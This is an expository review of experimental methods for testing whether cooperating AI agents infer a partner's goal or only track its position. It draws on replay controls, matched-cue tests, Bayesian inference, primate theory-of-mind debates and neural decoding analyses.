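Replaying a partner's recorded movements tests whether success depends on the partner responding. The live agent receives realistic input but can't change the partner's path. *Adaptability and Diversity in Simulated Turn-taking Behaviour* describes an early version of this test with simulated agents that had evolved to take turns. The researchers paired one agent with a recording of its usual partner and added noise to the recording. Some agents kept taking turns, but for others the turn-taking broke down as the noise increased.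 In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, the live agent's internal activity usually became less complex when its partner was a recorded "ghost", which suggests that the two had been adjusting to each other.

*CoPark* (2026) applies this control to parking. The same trained driver parked successfully in 84.7% of attempts among cars that reacted to it, 79.7% among cars that replayed recorded drives, and 80.4% among copies of itself. Most of its success therefore did not depend on other drivers making room. But each car had its own space to reach, so the drivers had to avoid one another more than work together.

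Adding a replayed partner to the nose-poke task would show whether one agent can do all the adjusting. It would also be a fairer test than one with missing coordinates, because the network would still receive an ordinary path. But it could not show that the agent infers a goal, because the recorded partner moves towards its port just as the live one did.

### Meeting new partners

To make the agents' cooperation more general, Jiang and colleagues added a third stage of training in which agents switched partners within a pool after every episode. The agents could then cooperate with partners they had never met. This rules out a convention private to one pair, but the whole pool could still share a convention, because all the agents had learned the same task in the same way.

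The handover robot's success depended heavily on its test partner. It succeeded in 96% and 80% of handovers with the partner from the other training run, which it had not trained with, but in only 31% with scripted partners that varied their timing. The learned partners in both runs had come to start immediately, so the robot's expectations suited either one. Training with a pool of its partner's earlier versions had not prevented this, because those versions all had much the same timing. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses a stricter test, pairing each agent with new partners from the familiar training procedure and from three other procedures.

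Swapping partners can also show which agent has improved. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, test every combination of an agent and its partner from before and after training. Write $J_{10}$ for the score of the trained agent with the untrained partner, and the other scores in the same way. The team's total gain is then:

$$J_{11}-J_{00} = (J_{10}-J_{00}) + (J_{01}-J_{00}) + (J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00})$$

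A team's gain from training can be split into the agent's own gain, the partner's own gain, and the extra gain from combining the two. In a short navigation experiment, the team gained 1.066 points, but the agent's own gain was −0.119, meaning that the trained agent did worse with the original partner than its untrained version had. A pair's rising score therefore doesn't show that each agent has learned to work with others.

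Atif and colleagues calculate the extra gain the same way, but with random partners instead of untrained ones. On the smaller grid, their predators caught prey together more often than random predators did in 20 of 24 comparisons. The pair achieved more than its members' separate contributions would predict in only two comparisons. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would produce this pattern. In the nose-poke task, by contrast, the extra gain should be large for almost any successful pair, because neither agent can earn the reward alone. A large gain there would confirm that the partner matters, but not show how the agent keeps track of it.

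### Waiting by comparing distances

The cooperating agents in the nose-poke task also learned to wait. An agent near its port stood still or backed away while its partner was far from the other port. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues recorded how much the gap shrank at the next step whenever one agent was more than two steps closer to its port than its partner was. The gap tended to shrink before correct pokes, but not before misses or in the solo phase.

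The difference between correct pokes and misses is partly due to how they are defined. If two agents poke within two steps of each other, the second can be at most two squares from its port when the first pokes. Any larger gap earlier in the trial must have closed by then, whether or not either agent waited for the other.

Agents that did more to close the gap by waiting also earned more reward in cross-play, where they were paired with other partners. Differences in waiting accounted for about a quarter of the variation in reward across 20 agents ($R^2 = 0.252$, $P = 0.024$). Waiting probably helped, though agents that had learned the task better in general might have both waited more and earned more.

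In the solo phase, the networks' estimates of future reward rose when an agent poked but stayed flat when its partner did. In the cooperative phase, the estimates also rose when the partner poked, but only if the agent was within two steps of its own port. This closely matches the reward rule, since an agent farther away can no longer arrive in time. The network had learned that a partner at its port is valuable when the agent is close to its own, which does not require modelling what the partner wants. The estimate helps train the network but does not choose the agent's actions.

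In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, senior author Weizhe Hong describes "striking parallels" between the mice and the agents, and suggests that common computational principles underlie both. One such principle may be a simple comparison of distances. Suppose an agent waits whenever its partner has over two steps farther to go to reach its port than the agent does, and otherwise keeps going. If the agent is one square away and its partner is six, it waits for three steps while the partner closes to three squares. It then steps in and pokes, and the partner pokes two steps later, just in time. If both agents follow the rule, only the one ahead ever waits, so they cannot get stuck waiting for each other.

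This rule fits the results of all the controls. It works wherever the ports are, fails without the partner's coordinates, and succeeds with any new partner that heads for its port. The agent doesn't need to remember the partner's past movements, but it must remember whether it has already poked and should now go to drink. The controls are good evidence that the agents use their partner's position, but they do not show that the agents represent its intention.

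An agent that followed the rule would poke too early if its partner walked up to the port for some other reason, but in this task the partner has little other reason to go there.

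## Telling a partner's goal apart from its position and movement

An agent that compares distances and an agent that infers goals behave alike as long as every partner that comes near intends to cooperate. To tell the two agents apart, a researcher has to give the partner another reason to come near. In a matched-cue test, the partner's position and recent moves are the same in every trial, but earlier events showed that it wants one thing in some trials and something else in others. An agent that tracks the partner's goal can treat these trials differently, while one that relies on position or recent movement cannot.

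### How much an agent's choice reveals

Suppose an agent and its partner each earn 4 points for meeting at a marked tile. The partner is three tiles away, walking down a corridor. In half the trials it is going to the tile, and in the other half it will turn off just before the tile to fetch something for itself. The agent can wait or leave for a solo reward of 1 point, and it gets nothing if it waits and the partner doesn't come. The only sign of the partner's goal is which counter, left or right, it visited ten steps earlier, before entering the corridor.

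The mutual information between the agent's action and the partner's goal measures how much the action reveals about the goal. An agent that relies on distance waits equally often in both kinds of trial, because the distance is always three tiles. Its action carries 0 bits about the goal, however often it waits.

Now take an agent that waits in 90% of trials when the partner is coming and in 10% when it is not. Overall, it waits in half the trials, so the calculation compares 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.5. The trials in which the partner is coming give:

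$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.531$$

The other trials give the same result, with waiting and leaving swapped, so the average is about 0.53 bits. An agent that never makes a mistake reaches the maximum of 1 bit.

An agent that did the reverse, leaving when the partner was coming and waiting when the partner was not, would also score 0.53 bits, so researchers should report the waiting rates as well. Small samples also inflate the score. Over 20 trials, an agent that waits at random will score about 0.04 bits on average.

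The rewards also matter if the agents have to learn the task. With the payoffs above, an agent that always waits earns an average of 2 points per trial, and one that always knows the partner's goal earns 2.5. This gives the agent only a modest incentive to learn to track the goal, and a score of zero might reflect only that. A solo reward of 2 points would strengthen the incentive, because always waiting and always leaving would both earn 2 points on average, while perfect tracking would earn 3.

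The researcher also has to choose where to match the partner's movements. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) offers a way to choose, based on comparing what a person would do next under each possible goal. A move reveals nothing about the goal if every goal would lead to it, so the paper uses the term "critical decision point" for a place where the goals would lead to clearly different moves. A matched-cue test needs such a point early in the trial, here the choice of counter, and none in the stretch just before the agent acts.

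### Inferring a goal by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal observer would use the partner's moves. Write $g$ for a possible goal, $a_k$ for the partner's move at step $k$, and $s_k$ for the situation in which it made that move. Then

$$P(g \mid a_1,\ldots,a_t) \propto P(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, g)$$

The observer starts with a probability for each goal. After every move, it multiplies each goal's probability by how likely a partner with that goal would have been to make the move, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

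Suppose the counters are an unreliable sign of the partner's goal. A partner that is coming to the meeting visits the left counter 80% of the time, and a partner with the other goal visits it 20% of the time. The goals start out equally likely, so after a visit to the left counter, the probability that the partner is coming is $\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$. Both goals require the same steps in the corridor, so the probability stays at 0.8 there. The agent has to remember this probability because nothing it can see in the corridor indicates the partner's goal.

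With a solo reward of 1 point, the agent should then wait, since waiting earns an expected $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ points. After a visit to the right counter it should leave, since waiting would earn an expected $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ points. It will therefore wait in 80% of the trials in which the partner is coming and 20% of the others, which gives a score of only 0.28 bits. This agent reasons perfectly from weak evidence, so a low score does not always mean poor inference.

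The same method can cover beliefs as well as goals. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) use the example of someone who opens a door, looks inside, closes it and turns around. An observer can explain this by supposing that the person wanted something and wrongly believed it was in the room.

*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) builds goal inference into two simulated agents. The agents start at opposite ends of a small maze and succeed if both reach the same button, red or blue. Each agent assigns a probability to every combination of buttons the two might press, and updates these probabilities by watching where the other goes. The researchers wrote these rules themselves, so the study illustrates goal inference but doesn't test whether training produces it.

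The model's evidence about the goal is surprisingly simple. It scores a partner's position for the blue button as

$$v_{\text{blue}} = \bigl(1-(m-0.5)\bigr)\,\frac{d_{\text{red}}}{d_{\text{red}}+d_{\text{blue}}}$$

where $d_{\text{red}}$ and $d_{\text{blue}}$ are the distances to the two buttons and $m$ is the highest probability in the agent's starting belief. If $m$ is 0.5, a partner one step from blue and three from red scores 0.75 for blue and 0.25 for red. Maisto and colleagues note that they could have used the partner's direction of movement as well, but that distance was enough in this maze.

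An agent can therefore use distance to infer its partner's goal, or use it instead of inferring one. Unlike an agent following a distance rule, an agent using the model keeps its belief when the distances stop being informative. The shortest route to either button runs down a central corridor, where the partner is equally far from both buttons until its last step. Each agent also carries its belief from one trial to the next, with the probability of either shared goal capped at 0.7. An agent that ended the last trial expecting red and one that ended it expecting blue will tend to head for different buttons, even if they see the partner in the same place. They would therefore pass a matched-cue test in which the earlier evidence came from the previous trial.

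In a control run, Maisto and colleagues stopped the agents from using position to infer the goal. The agents still learned at the end of each trial whether they had succeeded, but they kept switching between the buttons and did much worse. The researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to this feedback might have helped, so the size of the drop partly reflects how they set up the model.

In another simulation, only one agent knew which button was correct. A short, three-move route hid the agent's goal until the last move, whereas a five-move route around the edge revealed it early. The informed agent could help its partner by taking the longer route. An experimenter can use the same two routes to reveal or hide a partner's goal.

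Partners also make mistakes, and an agent has to decide whether an odd move is a slip or a change of plan. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) treats the partner's intention as a hidden state and slips as random noise in the resulting actions. Agents built this way cooperated better, but they also knew how often slips occurred, which may explain part of their advantage. A fair comparison would give the other agents the same information.

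### The behaviour-rule objection

An agent can pass the matched-cue test with the counters without representing a goal. It may have learned only that partners who visit the left counter usually turn up at the tile. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) raised this objection in *Chimpanzee minds* against research on whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know. To infer a mental state from behaviour, an animal must first recognise the behaviour. It could then make the same prediction from a rule linking that behaviour directly to what usually follows, without inferring a mental state.

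One experiment they criticize, by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, had a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for hidden food. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not seen where it was. Povinelli and Vonk reply that the subordinate could simply follow a rule of avoiding food that the dominant had faced while someone was hiding it. As a control, the experimenters replaced the dominant with another that had not been there. The rule covers that case too, because the new animal had not faced the food. Povinelli and Vonk write that with experiments of this kind, "control will chase control with no end in sight".

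Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what others will do. These categories can work because of what others think or see. *Minimal theory of mind* gives the example of Hannah, who steals only when she can see nobody's eyes. She succeeds because people whose eyes she cannot see usually cannot see her, but she only has to notice eyes.

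The primatologist Andrew Whiten had suggested in the 1990s that mind-reading might show up as an "intervening variable". Suppose any of four signs can show that a partner is coming, and each calls for three responses: waiting, clearing the path and fetching a plate. An animal with a separate rule for every combination needs 12 links. If all four signs feed one internal state and that state drives all three responses, it needs only seven. If the animal then learns to wait at a fifth sign, an intervening variable should lead it to clear the path and fetch a plate without further training, whereas an animal with separate rules would have to learn each response.

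Povinelli and Vonk agree that chimpanzees have intervening variables, but ask whether these stand for mental states or only for kinds of behaviour. The number of links cannot settle that. Economy is also a weak argument by itself, because an explanation that is simpler for the investigator does not necessarily describe what happens in the animal (Heyes, 1998, *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*).

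### Testing with a cue the animal has never seen on others

Heyes proposed an experiment in which chimpanzees could not find the answer from familiar behaviour. They would first try on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair would be opaque and the other see-through, but from a distance they would differ only in rim colour. The chimpanzees would never see anyone else wearing them.

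The chimpanzees would then learn a separate task in which someone hides food in one of four containers while one trainer watches and another is out of the room. Both trainers then point to a container, and the chimpanzee gets the food by following the one who watched. Once the chimpanzees had learned this, the experimenter would add occasional test trials in which both trainers stayed in the room, one wearing the red goggles and the other the blue. A chimpanzee that understood seeing should follow the trainer in the see-through pair. It could not have learned to do so from the test trials, because the rewards there would not favour either trainer.

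No one is out of the room during the test, so the chimpanzee can't rely on that old cue. The new cue, rim colour, means nothing unless the chimpanzee draws on its own experience. Povinelli and Vonk recommend a similar test with two coloured buckets. They require that the cue be arbitrary and that the animal has never seen how others behave with it.

In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews argues that this test is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism. A chimpanzee might learn that it could not respond to gestures while wearing the red bucket, and expect the same of anyone else who wears it. It would then be using a rule about behaviour, even though it learned the rule from its own experience. Andrews recommends studying whether chimpanzees look for explanations of odd behaviour, rather than whether they can predict what others will do.

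### What the objection means for trained networks

In its broadest form, the objection that an agent is only following a rule linking its partner's past behaviour to its own response applies to every trained network, because the network itself is such a rule. No behavioural test could show otherwise. But a network with a partner model would also follow such a rule, so the rule's existence is not evidence against a partner model. To tell whether the agent has one, researchers can look inside the network and check whether the rule is a list of separate links or passes through one state that represents the goal.

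Researchers who study AI agents can also use Whiten's prediction more effectively than those who study animals. They can teach an agent to wait when it sees a new sign, then stop all learning and check whether the sign also makes it clear the path. Success would be good evidence of a shared state, though that state might represent only that the partner will arrive soon. To test whether it represents a goal, researchers could block the corridor. An agent that represents the partner's destination should expect the partner to take another route, whereas an agent that has only linked the counter to an arrival through the corridor should not. Failure at the first test would also be informative, because a large network has little need to save capacity by replacing 12 separate links with a shared state.

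Heyes's test is easier to control with networks than with animals, because the training records show exactly which cues the agent has seen with which behaviour. An animal's history is partly unknown, and evolution may have prepared it to respond to certain cues. But a network may fail the test because of how its inputs are arranged. The agents of Jiang and colleagues, for example, receive their own coordinates and their partner's as separate inputs. If an agent learned from experience that carrying a red token made its own port worthless, nothing in that arrangement would make it apply the lesson to a partner carrying one. Success would be strong evidence that the agent uses its own experience to predict its partner, but failure would be only weak evidence about whether it tracks goals in familiar situations.

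### Machine Theory of Mind and the warning about shortcuts

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to apply these tests to neural networks. Its network, ToMnet, watched other agents move around a grid and learned to predict what they would do, but it did not cooperate with them.

One experiment with ToMnet separated which object an agent preferred from which was closest. Most agents had a favourite among four objects and a small penalty for each move. For 20% of agents, the penalty was so large that they generally took the closest object. If an agent had passed up nearer objects to reach a distant one, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet made the more cautious prediction that it would again take whatever was near. ToMnet's predictions from the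 same choice of object therefore differed depending on whether the agent had passed up nearer ones to reach it.

The best-known experiment concerned false beliefs. Each agent had to visit a star before going to its favourite object, and could see only a five-by-five window of squares. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would instantly swap places. An agent that saw the swap changed course, while one that missed it carried on towards the object's old location. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would react to nearby swaps and largely ignore distant ones, even though its own input covered the whole grid, including swaps that the agent missed.

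ToMnet made similar predictions when its training included no swaps, so it had not just memorised what agents do after a swap. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to what an agent could see, and it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. A rule that distant objects affect an agent's next move less than near ones would produce the same pattern. Such a rule can predict the result of a false belief without representing the belief.

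A further version is harder to explain in this way. The researchers trained ToMnet on agents with different fields of view and let it infer how far each agent could see based on that agent's past behaviour. ToMnet then predicted that agents with different ranges would react differently to swaps at the same distance. This is close to a matched-cue comparison, because the present scene can be the same while the agent's history differs. But the hidden property is how far the agent can see rather than its goal, and a distance rule with an adjustable range would still be enough to produce these predictions.

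Rabinowitz and colleagues also acknowledge that they never restricted what the observer itself could see and had not yet put ToMnet inside an agent that acts with others. Training rewarded ToMnet directly for predicting behaviour, whereas a cooperating agent benefits from a prediction only if it leads to a better action. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) made the false-belief test harder by requiring the observer to recall what an area was like when the agent last visited it. The evidence is therefore in the past, as in a matched-cue test, but the network still only observes the agent.

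Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, warned that networks could solve many tests of this kind by shortcuts. They suggested that a network could pass the false-belief test by using combinations of positions and distances. In the task where three agents cover three landmarks, they suggested that the starting layout could determine which agent goes to which landmark, without any agent inferring a goal. Their list includes studies that some of them had worked on. They say that these shortcuts are only possible, and that they have not shown that any network used them.

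In another of their examples, an agent avoids food when a dominant agent can see it. The agent could succeed by using the dominant's position and orientation and the position of the food. In that grid, those facts determine what the dominant sees, so a rule based on them can always give the right answer. Watching the agent there therefore cannot show whether it represents the dominant's view. A test that could show this would have to vary what the dominant sees while keeping the visible layout the same.

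The warning still applies to newer systems. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts before using them. Its method uses an advanced language model to look for simple rules that give the right answers, and a mutual-information score to flag telltale words. The language models found about 80% of the simple shortcuts.

### Recent tests with cooperating agents

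*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) comes close to a matched-cue test. In it, an agent has to work with a partner that it often cannot see. A separate part of the agent's network estimates the partner's location, intention and likely actions from what the agent has observed so far. If the partner disappeared four steps ago, for example, this part takes into account the places the partner could have reached since then. The researchers hide orientation from this part of the network because it would offer a shortcut.

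Hiding one cue does not control for the others, so the partner's last known position and earlier path can still reveal its intention. The researchers also train this part of the network specifically to estimate the partner's state. The design can show whether such an estimate helps the agent cooperate, but not whether agents develop one when rewarded only for teamwork.

Tessera and colleagues trained agents using only reward, alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions. Each partner began at a random point in its cycle, so the same visible action could lead to different next actions. If the cycle is left, left, right, for example, an agent that sees "left" once cannot tell what comes next. Agents with memory learned to predict their partners, while memoryless agents did worse and agents that could not observe anything failed. The agents with memory had clearly used their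 partners' earlier behaviour, but they only had to work out where each partner was in its cycle, because the partners had no goals to infer.

Researchers could turn the nose-poke task into a full matched-cue test by placing a second reward for the partner beside its port. Early in each trial, the agent would see which reward the partner wanted. The partner would then replay the same recorded approach either way. The agents would need training with both kinds of trial, because the agents in the original experiment never had a reason to tell them apart. After that training, an agent that still relied only on distance would poke equally often whichever reward its partner wanted.

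## Reading a partner's goal from an agent's network activity

An agent's internal activity can reveal differences that never show in its behaviour. Researchers who suspect that an agent tracks its partner's goal can therefore look for the goal in that activity, usually with a linear decoder. High decoding accuracy is easy to get, though, and how to interpret it depends on what else could have produced it.

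### Fitting the decoder and choosing baselines

For each possible goal, a linear decoder has a weight for every unit and a constant, so with 128 units and three goals, fitting it means choosing 387 numbers. A decoder with this many adjustable numbers could fit a small set of episodes by luck, so researchers measure its accuracy on episodes not used for fitting. Mon-Williams and colleagues used decoders similarly to look for information about a partner's ability.

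The data used to test the decoder must also be separated in time from the data used to fit it. Neighbouring moments in a recording are nearly identical, so if one is used for fitting and the other for testing, the decoder can succeed just by matching them. In their mouse recordings, Jiang and colleagues dropped any fitting sample within five seconds of the test sample.

The simplest baseline is chance, which is 33% with three goals. The second is the accuracy of always predicting the most common goal. If the partner chooses the same goal in 75% of episodes, a decoder that always predicts that goal will be right 75% of the time without using the network's activity. Researchers can remove this advantage by calculating accuracy for each goal separately and averaging the results, which lowers that decoder's score to 33%.

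A third baseline applies the same decoder to the raw observation, the numbers that enter the network. If the decoder does equally well on these, the network has not made the goal easier to read. The last baseline uses only the partner's position relative to its possible targets. It should include any simple calculation that a cue-following agent could make, such as picking the target nearest to the partner, because the aim is to test whether the network's activity reveals more than such calculations do.

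### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen and colleagues used decoders on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. Nobody told the agents which landmark to take. At every step, the team in effect lost points for each collision and for the gap between each landmark and its nearest agent:

$$\text{reward} = -\left(N_{\text{collisions}} + D_1 + D_2 + D_3\right)$$

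$D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ are the three gaps. The team therefore does best with one agent on each landmark and no collisions.

Each agent received 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the three landmarks and two partners relative to itself. It did not receive its partners' velocities. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units each and no memory. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers stopped training and recorded another 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For each of the 25 steps, they fitted separate decoders to predict which landmark each agent would be covering at the end of the episode.

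In the 2018 version, decoders predicted the partners' final landmarks from the first hidden layer with 50 to 70% accuracy. Chance was 33%, and with about 1,000 test episodes the random error around it is only about 1.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain the result. In the 2023 journal version, Matiisen and colleagues used every episode for testing once and reported 55 to 80%. Accuracy was above chance at the first step and rose as the episode went on.

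The decoders did worse on the second hidden layer, perhaps because that layer is more involved in choosing the action. They were close to chance on the raw observations and no better on the network's output. The output result is weak evidence about whether the agent used the information, because the output is a push in some direction, and a push to the left points to landmark 1 only if landmark 1 is on the left.

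### Favourite landmarks

These accuracies come from agents trained with a modified method, because the original agents were too predictable. In one training run, each landmark had exactly one agent in 48% of episodes. Among those episodes, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99%, agent 1 covered landmark 1 in 74%, and agent 2 covered landmark 2 in 75%. A decoder could be right about agent 3 almost every time by always predicting "landmark 3", regardless of the network's activity.

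The fixed layout of the agents' input helped them keep to a convention. Each agent's observation always listed the same partner in the same place, so the agent could learn that the partner listed first would leave a certain landmark free. Matiisen and colleagues trained new agents while shuffling the agents' order at the start of every episode, which made such assumptions useless. This removed most of the agents' preferences for particular landmarks and most of the advantage of always giving the same answer. They think the small remaining preferences explain why the decoders did slightly better than chance on the observations and outputs.

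The reported accuracies therefore apply to the shuffled agents. They don't show whether the original agents also represented their partners' targets, because always giving the same answer would have scored nearly as well for those agents.

### Partners with fixed targets

Matiisen and colleagues also tested whether a trained agent could adapt to partners that never changed their targets. They called these partners "Sheldon" agents, after a television character who always sits in the same spot. Two Sheldon agents went straight to two of the three landmarks, leaving one for the trained agent. The table shows how often the three agents covered all the landmarks, with trained agents taken from the same training run as before.

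| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

With their usual partners, the agents succeeded in 48% of episodes. When paired with Sheldon agents, each did better than this if its favourite landmark was free, because the Sheldon agents reliably did their part. But agents 1 and 2 almost always failed when only landmark 3 was free, as did agent 3 when only landmark 1 or 2 was free. Agents 1 and 2 sometimes succeeded with each other's favourite landmarks, which they had sometimes taken during training.

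The partners made their targets very clear by going straight to them, so the agents' failure to take the one free landmark is good evidence that they were following a convention. Any information their networks contained about their partners rarely led them to a landmark they were not used to covering.

The shuffled agents did better with Sheldon agents, succeeding in 40% of episodes, compared with 31% for the original agents. With their usual partners, the shuffled agents succeeded in 43% of episodes and the original agents in 55%. These figures are averages over five training runs. The shuffled agents' success also varied much less from one free landmark to another, so they must have been adjusting to where their partners were. They could have done this by heading for a landmark with no other agent near it, without working out where anyone was going.

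Training with several versions of each partner did not have the same benefit. It raised success with the usual partners to 61%, but success with Sheldon agents stayed at about 30% because the versions still developed favourite landmarks. Varied partners help only if they differ in the behaviour the agent has to adapt to.

### A goal or a set of distances?

At the first step, the partners have not yet done anything that could reveal a goal. A decoder that beats chance there must be relying mainly on the layout, and Matiisen and colleagues suggest that it may in effect assume that each agent goes to the closest landmark. Their comparison with the raw observations does not rule this out, because a linear decoder can't find the closest landmark from raw coordinates. If a partner is at $p$ and two landmarks are at $l_1$ and $l_2$, the difference between the squared distances is

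$$|p-l_1|^2-|p-l_2|^2 = |l_1|^2-|l_2|^2-2\,p\cdot(l_1-l_2)$$

The landmarks are in new places in each episode, so the last term multiplies one input by another, which a linear decoder can't do. It could compute the expression if the landmarks never moved, because the expression would then be a weighted sum of the partner's coordinates plus a constant.

A hidden layer can easily get around this problem. Each of its units sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. One unit can therefore compute how far the partner is to the right of a landmark, and another how far it is to the left. Their sum is the horizontal distance. Two more units can compute the vertical distance, so 12 of the 128 units would be enough for one partner and all three landmarks. A linear decoder could then add the horizontal and vertical distances and pick the landmark with the smallest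 total.

The hidden layer's advantage over the observations could thus come entirely from calculating distances. A fairer baseline would be a simple rule that always picks the landmark closest to the partner, but neither version of the study reports one. An untrained copy of the network would also be a useful baseline, because even random weights produce units that switch on in different layouts, which may make the closest landmark easier to decode.

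The network's design also limits what the decoder could have found, because the network has no memory and no direct information about its partners' velocities. Whenever the agent's current observations are the same, its hidden activity must be the same, even if its partner's goal is different. The agent would therefore fail any matched-cue test in which the evidence about the goal came earlier. In Bayesian terms, it can form an expectation from the present layout but can't update it using its partner's earlier moves.

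Such an expectation could still depend on more than which landmark is nearest to the partner. Suppose agent B is 3 units from landmark 1 and 4 from landmark 2, while agent C is 1 unit from landmark 1 and 6 from landmark 2. The nearest-landmark rule predicts that both will go to landmark 1, but a better prediction is that C will get there first and B will take landmark 2. Researchers could test the decoder only on episodes like this, where a partner ends up somewhere other than its nearest landmark. If the decoder were often right, the hidden layer would have to reflect how the agents' choices depend on each other.

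The agents may not need to predict which landmark each partner will go to. The decoders were not perfectly accurate even at the end of an episode, when the partners are usually at their landmarks. Matiisen and colleagues explain that an agent only has to work out whether its own intended landmark will be available. They call this kind of intention reading "rather simplistic", but argue that it is a necessary building block for reading more complex intentions. The evidence can be explained by a useful recombination of distances, without a separate representation of the partner's goal.

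### Isolating the partner's share of the activity

A decoded goal is harder to interpret when the agent and its partner move together, because activity that follows the agent's own position will also match the partner's. Jiang and colleagues addressed a similar problem in their nose-poke task by measuring "unique variance", the variation in a network's activity that only one agent's location can explain.

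They first used both agents' locations to predict the activity of one agent's hidden units, and measured how much of the variation they could explain. They then shifted the partner's path in time and repeated the calculation. In a 500-step recording, for example, a shift of 60 steps pairs the partner's location at step 1 with the network's activity at step 61, and the end of the path wraps round to the beginning. The path itself stays realistic but no longer lines up with the activity. The partner's unique share is the resulting loss:

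$$U_{\text{partner}} = V(\text{self},\text{partner}) - \overline{V(\text{self},\text{shifted partner})}$$

$V$ is the share of variation explained, and the bar marks an average over many random shifts. To find the agent's unique share, the researchers shifted the agent's path instead of the partner's.

Suppose the two paths together explain 50% of the variation. If shifting the partner's path reduces the total to 42%, the partner's unique share is 8%. If shifting the agent's own path instead reduces the total to 15%, its own unique share is 35%. The remaining 7% could be explained by either path, so it is counted in neither unique share.

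In the 20 cooperating agents, the partner's unique share was higher than in the solo phase, and the agent's own unique share was lower. The rise is more informative than the fall, because cooperating agents approach their ports together, which makes their paths more alike and tends to shrink both shares. The fall may partly reflect this overlap, so it does not necessarily mean that the network had less information about the agent's own position.

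The method gave similar results in mice. In the same animal, the partner's unique share was larger just before a correct poke, when the mouse needed to coordinate, than while it was drinking, but the mouse's own share hardly changed. Mice with a larger partner share also waited in more trials, though this accounted for only about 16% of the variation between animals.

In these results, cooperation is associated with stronger tracking of the partner's location, but the network receives the partner's coordinates directly, so the tracking is not evidence that it infers anything. Some of the share attributed to the partner may belong to the partner's port, because the port's position is also in the input and the partner often visits it.

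Researchers could extend the method to goals by adding the partner's goal as a third variable. They would keep both paths in place, shuffle only the goals between trials, and measure how much explanatory power was lost. In the original task the loss would have to be zero, because the partner's goals never differ between trials. The method would therefore need a task in which partners take similar paths in pursuit of different goals.

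### Activity that two agents share

Another approach compares the two agents' networks. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, a *Nature* study from the same laboratory, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent had its own recurrent network and saw the other only when it was nearby. An "explorer" earned reward for visiting new squares, and a "chaser" earned reward mainly for colliding with the explorer. This main task was competitive, but the researchers also found shared activity in three other environments, including one that rewarded both agents for interacting.

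To find the shared activity, they gave every unit in each network a weight and added up the weighted activities, which produced one signal per network. They chose the weights to make the two signals vary together as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{u,v}\ \operatorname{cov}(Xu,\;Yv)$$

$X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' activity over time, and $u$ and $v$ are weight vectors of fixed length. The researchers looked for further pairs of signals in the same way. They counted a pair as shared only if its signals were more strongly related than those found after shifting the recordings in time. Trained chasers and explorers had several shared signals, while agents rewarded only for exploring had almost none.

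Two networks can share activity without modelling each other, because they may be responding to the same thing. As the chaser closes in, both agents experience the same fall in the distance between them. If one signal in each network correlates at 0.8 with that distance, and the two signals are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The agents also see equally far, so they come into each other's view at the same moment. In the nose-poke task, the ports' new positions would have a similar effect, since both networks receive them at the same time.

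Zhang and colleagues tested whether similar inputs alone could produce shared signals by letting the exploration-only agents see their partners, either nearby or anywhere on the grid. These agents still had almost no shared signals, so similar inputs are not enough. But the agents got no reward for responding to their partners and could learn to ignore them. The control therefore does not rule out that the chaser and explorer each learned to track the same visible distance.

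The mouse experiments have a similar gap, because their controls can't rule out that two mice in the same encounter were responding to the same events. Activity in two mice was correlated when they interacted freely, but there were no significant shared signals when a divider separated them. Mice from different pairs also showed no correlation above chance. These controls do rule out effects of the general surroundings, such as lighting or the time since the session began.

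A stricter test would first remove from both networks' activity whatever the agents' positions and movements could explain, then look for shared activity in what was left. Researchers could also have a chaser follow a recording of an explorer. Any chaser activity that still matched the recorded explorer's would not depend on mutual influence between the two agents.

Zhang and colleagues also used decoders on an agent's activity to identify collisions and whether the partner was approaching or escaping. The decoders worked on chasers and explorers but not on the exploration-only agents, as expected, since those agents normally received no information about their partners. Approach and escape are movements, defined by whether a step brings an agent closer to the other's last position or farther from it, so a network could detect them by comparing two successive positions.

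Removing the ten strongest shared signals from the chaser's network made the chaser collide with the explorer less often and lose sight of it more. Removing a similar amount of other activity had no significant effect. The chaser evidently used something in the shared signals, but it would fail in the same way if it had only lost track of the explorer's position.

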